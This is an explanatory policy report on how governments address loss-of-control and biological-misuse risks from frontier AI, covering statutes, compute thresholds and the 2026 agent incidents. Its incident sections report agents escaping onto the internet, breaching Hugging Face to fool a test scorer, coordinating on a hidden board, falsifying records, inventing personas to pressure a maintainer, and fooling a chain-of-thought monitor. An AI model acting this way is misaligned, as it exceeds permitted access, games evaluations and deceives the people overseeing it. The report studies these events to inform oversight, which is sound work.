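# How governments are responding to catastrophic risks from advanced AI: loss of control and biological misuse

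## What dangers are lawmakers responding to, and what kinds of action can governments take?

Governments in the United States, Europe and elsewhere are deciding how to guard against two dangers from the most capable AI systems. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intent of its developers or users, who cannot promptly stop or correct it. The other is biological misuse, in which a person uses AI to help design, make or release a harmful pathogen or toxin. Either could in principle kill a great many people in one event, and laws on the subject call this catastrophic risk.

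Most of these laws concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and frontier developers, the companies that train them. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing software and answering questions about chemistry, without being built specifically for either. Developers train a model by showing it an enormous amount of data and adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, until its output improves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so several laws also address theft of the weights.

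A model by itself only produces output. An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, so that it can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, points out that an agent's failures can do harm before anyone has a chance to intervene.

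### The two dangers, and why one bill often covers both

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep an online service running whatever happens, but a monitoring program keeps pausing the agent. The agent switches off the monitor, copies itself to a second server and reports that all is well. When staff shut down the original, the copy keeps running. Nobody intended any harm. Researchers have seen parts of this behaviour in laboratory tests. Bengio and colleagues describe models that, when told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In another test, a model copied what the researchers had presented as its own weights to a new server. Lawmakers also cite later incidents, including one at OpenAI in July 2026.

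The term "loss of control" covers a wide range of events, which explains some of the disagreement about it. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, with human extinction as the most extreme outcome. An agent that escapes its restrictions for an afternoon would not meet that definition, though it might well qualify under American statutes, which refer only to a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. The same report lists three conditions that must all hold for the severe kind: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

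In biological misuse, a person uses AI to cause harm. For example, someone with a little laboratory training might want to grow a dangerous virus but find the published methods hard to follow, keep losing cultures, and have no colleague it would be safe to ask. An AI model that can diagnose the failed step provides the help a colleague would. The model is helping, as its developer built it to do, but the safeguard that should have made it refuse has failed. How much this matters depends on uplift, meaning how much better the person does with AI than with other available sources, usually the internet.

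Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction and biological misuse as malicious use. But the California legislature named both dangers together when it passed the first of the American laws, and the main federal bill also treats them together. The best reason for doing so is that both dangers arise from the same few models, and the developer is the first to see evidence of either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the legislature cited, notes that the companies know the most about what their models can do, and it uses the history of tobacco and oil firms to show what can happen when companies keep such information to themselves. Requiring developers to test their models, secure the weights, publish a safety plan and report dangerous incidents is useful whichever danger turns out to be real.

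Loss of control and biological misuse also involve overlapping capabilities. An agent that can complete a long technical project is harder to stop and more useful to an attacker. According to Bengio and colleagues, agents can already operate specialised biological design software for people who could not use it themselves.

The measures that act closest to the harm address only one of the two dangers. A bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" for powerful models, but shutting down a model does little to stop a person who already has instructions for making a biological weapon. Nor does checking orders for synthetic DNA do much about an AI agent that has disabled its monitor. For this reason, some proposals deal with a single danger, while others cover both.

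### What makes a risk catastrophic in law

"Catastrophic" is too vague a word for a court to apply, so drafters attach numbers to it. The model for most American texts is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, which usually goes by its bill number, SB 53. The legal archive AGORA reproduces it in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). There a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property losses of over $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

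- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Such a law can apply before anyone has died, because the numbers describe an event whose likelihood a developer must assess and plan for. This is one way to cope with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments may fix the wrong measures in place if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

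Under SB 53, a billion dollars lost across thousands of unrelated scams would not count, because no single incident reaches that figure. The law also excludes risk from information that a person could find in substantially similar form outside an AI model, which in effect makes uplift part of the legal test. Serious injuries count alongside deaths, though short accounts tend to omit this. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, for instance, refers only to more than fifty deaths.

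California's threshold of 50 people has no scientific basis, and New York initially chose a different number. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its original threshold was 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to a comparison in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Three months later the governor signed an amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which uses California's wording and its threshold of 50. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law-firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

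The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same two figures but adds cyber weapons to the list, replaces "expert-level" help with help "that is not publicly available", and does not count a fall in share prices as property damage. It also counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whereas California counts it only if it causes death or bodily injury.

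### Why laws count computing power

A casualty figure describes the harm a law is meant to prevent, but a company cannot use it to determine whether the law applies when it starts training a model. Drafters therefore use a compute threshold, so that legal duties begin once the number of calculations used in training passes a set figure.

Computation is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A machine doing a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to do that many.

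Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb: six operations for each parameter (roughly, each adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. About two of the six go into the model's prediction, and the other four into working out how to correct it. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

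6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives the same estimate. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the European Union presumes a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This model used nearly four times that amount, but less than two fifths of the American threshold. Epoch estimates that Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds both thresholds.

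SB 53 offers a clue to why lawmakers use training compute instead of a direct test of danger. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, considering, among other things, whether a developer can know in advance that the law will cover it, whether the determination is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria, because a company has to budget for chips before it trains a model, but nobody can test the model until it exists. Compute is also a fair proxy for ability. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) notes the link between training compute and benchmark scores. A high threshold also spares small firms. SB 53 further limits its heaviest duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which Brookings estimates to be about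 five to eight companies.

The main weakness of compute thresholds is that outsiders have trouble verifying whether a model crosses them. Many developers do not publish the details of their training compute, so Epoch AI has to infer it from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Epoch gives a "speculative" estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, with a probable range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. The American threshold falls inside that range, so an outsider could not tell with any confidence whether the model exceeded it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that existing threshold regimes include no independent technical way to check what a company reports.

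Compute thresholds also become outdated in two opposite ways. First, the number of models above a fixed threshold keeps growing, because training compute at the frontier has doubled roughly every six months. Epoch identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model trained with over 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025 it projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Second, a model below the threshold can become more capable than the drafters assumed, because a developer can let it compute for longer each time it answers or train a small model on the output of a large one. Ansari suggests that extra computation at the time of use might let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations match one that would otherwise need 10²⁶, and concludes that thresholds are useful for a first screening but not enough by themselves. That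 seems right, and SB 53 partly acknowledges it in its findings, which say that smaller models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

The available remedies mostly address the first way a threshold can go out of date, by becoming too low. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official could raise the compute threshold by regulation and would have to review it at least every two years. The official could not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with less compute would remain uncovered until Congress acted again. In California, the legislature decides whether to change the threshold, and it will receive the Department of Technology's first recommendations by January 1, 2027.

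### The instruments

Governments and companies respond to these dangers with instruments of very different force, and news reports often run them together.

Officials can announce a position in a speech or social media post, but this creates no legal duty. In September 2026, for example, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that AI companies "can self-regulate", and President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). A resolution is a formal vote by one or both chambers of a legislature, normally to express an opinion, though a joint resolution in Congress goes to the president like a bill and can become law. A voluntary commitment is a company's own promise. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks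 are written plans for finding and reducing catastrophic risks from the companies' models, and a company can rewrite its plan unless a law prevents it.

An executive order is a president's written direction to federal agencies, and the next president can revoke it. In January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. In 2026 he signed an order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models that are voluntary for companies, Allison Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call reported. An agency rule is a binding regulation that a government department writes under a power the legislature has given it, usually after publishing a draft and taking public comments. A statute is a law passed by the legislature. It can impose duties and penalties directly, as SB 53 does, or tell an agency to fill in the details, as the FRONTIER Act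 would by giving the Commerce Department 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

### How a bill becomes law in Washington

A federal statute begins as a bill that a member introduces in the House of Representatives or the Senate. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). After introduction, a bill goes to one or more committees that specialise in its subject. A committee may hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it to the full chamber. It may also take no action, and most bills end this way. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act at the committee stage, before the Energy and Commerce Committee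 and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee.

If the committee approves a bill, the chamber's leaders decide whether it gets a vote. Both chambers pass bills by simple majority, but most bills in the Senate first need the votes of 60 of its 100 members to end debate, so a bill usually needs some support from both parties. The two chambers must pass the same text before the bill goes to the president.

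The president can sign or veto a bill that Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the members voting in each chamber, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. A bill that the president leaves unsigned for ten days, not counting Sundays, becomes law unless Congress has adjourned and so prevented its return, in which case it dies. The president has come out against new restrictions on AI companies, so a bill that imposes them may need enough votes to override a veto. In mid-September 2026, Roll Call found that no AI safety bill had enough support even to pass.

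Bills also face a deadline because each Congress lasts two years. The current one, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not completed the legislative process by then lapses, even if one chamber has passed it. A member of the next Congress can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and starts over in committee. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, for example, got an AI bill out of committee in the previous Congress, but it went no further, and in September 2026 they were still working on its successor.

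## What evidence of loss of control do lawmakers cite, and how strong is it?

Until the summer of 2026, concern about loss of control was based mainly on laboratory tests and small mishaps. Between July 21 and August 5, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and a British government institute each disclosed that AI agents under test had attacked real companies or people. Members of Congress have cited these incidents ever since. The OpenAI case is the largest and best documented, and most of the argument depends on it.

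### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measures how well a model can attack software. In each exercise, the agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI runs such tests with some safeguards switched off to learn the most a model can do before deciding what protections the public version needs.

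Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, played a small part. Many of the exercises may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another.

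They should not have been discussing anything. OpenAI meant these agents to work alone and offline, but they began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service, which became a message board, and some of them reached the internet. OpenAI gives the sequence in its technical report:

- May 12: an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a file.
- May 26: agents got onto the internet. Around the same time an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and saw internet access that the company had not allowed.
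- June 27: a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- July 4 to 7: agent activity knocked out the internal service. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, rebuilt it (which erased the board) and let testing resume.
- July 8: agents set up a new board and reached the internet again.
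- July 11 to 13: agents ran their own commands inside Hugging Face's production systems.
- July 16: Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
- July 19 to 21: another alert led OpenAI to its own agents. It made the connection to Hugging Face on July 20 and told the public on July 21.

By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken full control of at least one machine, collected production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days and contacted the FBI before OpenAI understood what had happened.

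Hugging Face was the main victim, but the agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, and used someone's account on another service to store material for the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, they also attacked OpenAI, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. The attacks compromised computer systems and private data and took up weeks of work for the people who had to clean up, but the harm was far below the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in American statutes.

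### What the outside investigators saw

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The figures that politicians quote come from their investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

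The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included each agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

Their account of the motive differs from early news reports, which said the agents were stealing answers. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so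 the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night.

The transcripts suggest that the agents recognised they were doing something forbidden, although Fortune (2026) reported in July that they may not even have thought of it as cheating. In one transcript that OpenAI published, an agent observes that the attack on Hugging Face is "arguably unauthorized" and then weighs that against reaching its goal. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in. A few declined, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

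At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain records that agents had falsified. The examples were small, easy to spot and intended to trick the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary published a day later, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The finding is still a problem for anyone drafting a law, because inspectors would rely on this kind of record.

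The investigators acknowledge major limits on what they could examine. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and nearly all the evidence is from July 7 to 13, so it excludes the first signs in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The investigators also did not examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how training had produced the behaviour, and they could not run the research model. OpenAI could remove confidential material, but the investigators report that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

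A less obvious weakness is that the three investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, which were far too long for them to read themselves. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. They also acknowledge in a footnote that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. The counts of agents and messages are probably their most reliable findings, since they had the board itself. Their explanations of why the agents acted as they did depend more on what GPT-5.6 Sol picked out.

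### Anthropic, Meta and the British test

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three of its Claude models had broken into three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in an environment run by its contractor, Irregular, had left the connection open, so the models got online without escaping from anything.

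The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. It then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company. An unreleased research model broke into one firm's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had noticed the attack.

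Anthropic first concluded that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that connects a model to its tools. It meant that people had set up the test badly and the models had behaved more or less as asked. In a reassessment written after the end of August, the company took much of this back and blamed "biased reasoning", in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness. It had also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as bad.

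Anthropic changed its mind after running experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the original run and edited its input so that the internet looked more obviously real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but still attacked, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The research model's good behaviour is also less reassuring now, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it.

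Meta's case resembles Anthropic's. On August 5, Meta announced that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, again after a configuration error (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Irregular had also run this test. An unnamed source cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, made changes inside the victim's systems. Meta published far less than the other two companies, so its case adds another incident but little explanation.

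Two days later, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the test had gone wrong and whether Meta had told any federal agency. Her letter is one of the clearest examples of a lawmaker using the evidence (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). In it, she describes the incidents at the three companies as the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models attacking real targets on their own, and argues for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. She is right that the models chose the targets, but she also writes of their "successful efforts" to get online, when only OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier to do that.

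The fourth disclosure came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after release. In late July, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. When somebody objected, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI's staff shut everything down within about an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm.

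The agents did not escape here either, because AISI had deliberately connected them to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions and was more surprised that AISI had not restricted the network. AISI acknowledges that it set up some of the exercises wrongly, which gave the agent reason to think that no legitimate solution existed. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

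It was also unclear at first whether the agent had mistaken the maintainer for a character in a game. AISI tested this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). When researchers replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often.

### The earlier record and the insiders

Similar incidents had occurred before the summer. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. METR scored each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. It found elements of both in 25 cases, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on a closer look.

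The 44 cases cannot be used to estimate how often such incidents happen. METR picked 18 of them for being interesting, from more than 100 instances of cheating in its own tests. Another 21 came from the safety documents that Anthropic publishes with new models, which may only show that Anthropic publishes more than its competitors. Two came from companies that wished to stay anonymous. METR also warns that it would not know about worse incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

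No agent in the 44 listed cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR also judged, based on models from February and March 2026, that agents were well short of being able to keep a rogue copy running against a determined effort to shut it down. These findings are less reassuring now, because by July OpenAI's agents were falsifying records, though only in small tests.

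Warnings from people inside the companies are another kind of evidence. On September 16 a coalition of 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts", which it does not identify (ARI (2026)). It also refers to a "wave of multi-agent AI incidents". That is an exaggeration, since each of Anthropic's cases involved a single agent working alone.

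Some insiders gave public warnings that autumn. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's safety culture "broken", *Digital Market Reports* wrote. OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support ways of slowing automated AI development.

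People who give up a well-paid job to say something unwelcome deserve a hearing, and they may know of incidents that outsiders do not. But a forecast of extinction is a judgement, which legislators cannot check as they could a log. Insiders are most useful when they testify about specific events, such as who saw the June 27 alert and why the run continued.

### Checking Senator Sanders's claims

The most common conclusion from this evidence is that Congress should act, and Senator Bernie Sanders has taken the strongest position. On September 3, he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Sanders, makes several factual claims that can be checked against the incident reports.

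Sanders's figures of over 1,000 agents and tens of thousands of messages are sound, though both are a little below the investigators' counts. He is wrong that the public learned this in July. OpenAI revealed the message board at a security conference on August 5, and the counts appeared on August 26.

Sanders also writes that it took OpenAI "nearly two weeks to discover this breach", which is fair for the agents' escape onto the internet but somewhat too long for the attack on Hugging Face. Agents in the July tests reached the internet on July 8, and the alert that exposed them came eleven days later, on July 19. The break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents nine days later, on July 20. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, puts the delay at a week, which fits if one counts from the end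 of the attack. Sanders's figure also understates OpenAI's lapse, because agents had first reached the internet on May 26, almost eight weeks before the July alert, and a team at the company noticed at about that time.

Sanders quotes three "secret messages," but the one that begins "OH MY GOD!" comes from an agent's chain of thought. The agent was reacting to its discovery of the board and did not send these words to another agent.

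Two other claims, both by Sanders, go further than the evidence. He says the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all involved AI "escaping human control" and "violating the law". As with Blunt Rochester's letter, the first description fits OpenAI much better than the other two companies. None of the companies' reports establishes that any law was broken, though Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI in late August as part of an investigation. Sanders also says that no company has taken meaningful steps to honour its promises to stop if safety falls behind. A week earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had paused some training and that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold. That may be too little or too late, but it was a significant sacrifice.

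### Warning shots or testing accidents?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get". According to Forkast, Representative Ted Lieu said in August that AISI's findings made it more urgent to pass his "kill switch" bill by the end of the year.

On this reading, the important facts are that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face and that many went ahead after recognising that they should not. The behaviour may also have come from training. OpenAI found that agents probed beyond the task's limits and sent each other unauthorised messages more often during a training run that contributed to the research model. It also found that training had reinforced some of the cheating. If so, better security will not be enough to prevent such behaviour.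 Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with better security.

Sceptics answer that each company told its models to hack something, removed the usual safeguards, and in several cases set them a task they could not complete honestly. OpenAI's follow-up work partly supports them. When it repeated the exercise with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The company also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. That seems unlikely, at least for OpenAI, since Hugging Face announced the breach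 first and OpenAI ended up with a subpoena and a delayed product.

The point about missing safeguards is correct, but developers routinely test their newest models without them, so a law would have to address such tests. Monitoring may also fail. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's chain of thought, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model insisted that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated that claim as true too.

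The sceptics have a stronger case about scale. None of these incidents comes close to loss of control in the strict sense that Bengio and colleagues use. OpenAI's staff could stop the runs once they understood what was happening, but they failed to understand it for eleven days, despite several earlier hints. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned exercise. Some of OpenAI's agents are a partial exception, because they dropped their own exercises to gather credentials and access for the group, but even that began as a way to pass the test.

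If the incidents are warning shots, lawmakers need rules that apply inside companies before a model is released. The model that did most of the damage was never meant for release, so a law covering only public models would not have applied to it. Such rules might set containment standards, bring in outside evaluators, or let an official halt a training run. The Sanders bill goes furthest in this direction, but the incidents alone do not justify a permanent ban, because the case for one also depends on forecasts about much more capable systems.

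If these were testing accidents, the remedy looks more like laboratory safety, with isolated test environments, live monitoring, and a duty to tell victims quickly. These measures would need to cover contractors, since Irregular was involved in both the Anthropic and Meta cases. A pause would be disproportionate, and a ban on testing without safeguards could do harm by leaving developers and governments knowing less about what the models can do.

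Both readings support mandatory incident reporting and some kind of independent investigation. Whether state law already required OpenAI to report is a separate question. Apart from what Hugging Face and AISI disclosed, the public knows about these events largely because the companies chose to publish, and Anthropic's first account was milder than its second. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. Investigators with that access could test whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Such testing would do more than anything else to settle the dispute, but OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood did not cover that question.

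## What evidence is there that AI could help someone make a biological weapon?

No one is publicly known to have made a biological weapon with AI's help, so lawmakers' evidence on this danger comes mostly from experiments rather than from anything like the Hugging Face incident. Researchers have had novices do laboratory work, asked volunteers to plan imaginary attacks, and given AI models and professional virologists the same questions. In August 2026, the journal *Science* also published a study of the first viruses whose entire genomes were written by an AI model. The results seem to conflict, partly because they concern two different kinds of AI system.

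### Chatbots and biological models

General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude could guide people without much training through work that now takes a specialist.

Unlike chatbots, biological models are trained on DNA or protein data to predict what a change to a gene will do or to write new sequences. Using one well takes expertise, so the worry is less about novices than about a skilled team designing something worse than nature has produced.

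Rules for chatbots can put the duties on a handful of companies, which can train their models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, suspend suspicious accounts and vet the scientists who need fuller access. Little of this works for a biological model that anyone can download. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the tools that the analysis assessed in detail and classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source.

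Compute thresholds miss these models too. The largest version of Evo 2, a leading DNA model, has about 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fiftieth of the American threshold. The revoked Executive Order 14110 had a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general one. Other proposals would control data. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham, and his colleagues want tiered access to data that could be used to train a model to make viruses more dangerous, according to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* Governments can also check orders for synthetic DNA, the step that turns a design into physical material.

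The two kinds of system are starting to merge, because a chatbot-based agent can operate a biological model for a user. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND tested seven leading models in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* Many of the models picked a suitable tool about 80% of the time when told what function it should perform, but did worse when the question described a realistic project. They could run the two tools they were tested on, though not reliably. Closed models often refused. If agents get better at this, the expertise needed to use a biological model will offer less protection, and the safeguards on chatbots will matter for both kinds of system.

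### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on chatbots comes from a trial that the research group Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The organisers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no instructions. Of the participants, 77 were chosen at random to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

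Four people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial could have missed a real benefit to novices, because only nine people finished, far fewer than the organisers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis they added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks and estimated that chatbot users were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so chatbots might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chance of success.

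There were some signs that the chatbots helped. The chatbot group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55% of the other group), although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Over the eight weeks, the chatbot users came to see the chatbots as less helpful, while the people without them became more confident that a chatbot would have helped.

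Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) later reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks with colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. One task began with a choice made on a computer, before any hands-on work. The original analysis had counted 56 members of the chatbot group as getting this right, but the review found that only 29 of them had then used a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) completed the physical part, about twice the rate the original count implied. Bad advice from the chatbots was one reason for the bad plans, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

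That is a good reason to expect more uplift from a repeat of the trial, but better advice does not guarantee a finished experiment, and nobody seems to have published a repeat. METR, one of whose staff helped lead the trial, puts its cost at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year. METR considers the money less of an obstacle than people assume, since some written biology tests cost as much to develop. The time is a harder problem to solve, and the models in the trial were already out of date when the results came out in February 2026.

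### Exams and imaginary attacks

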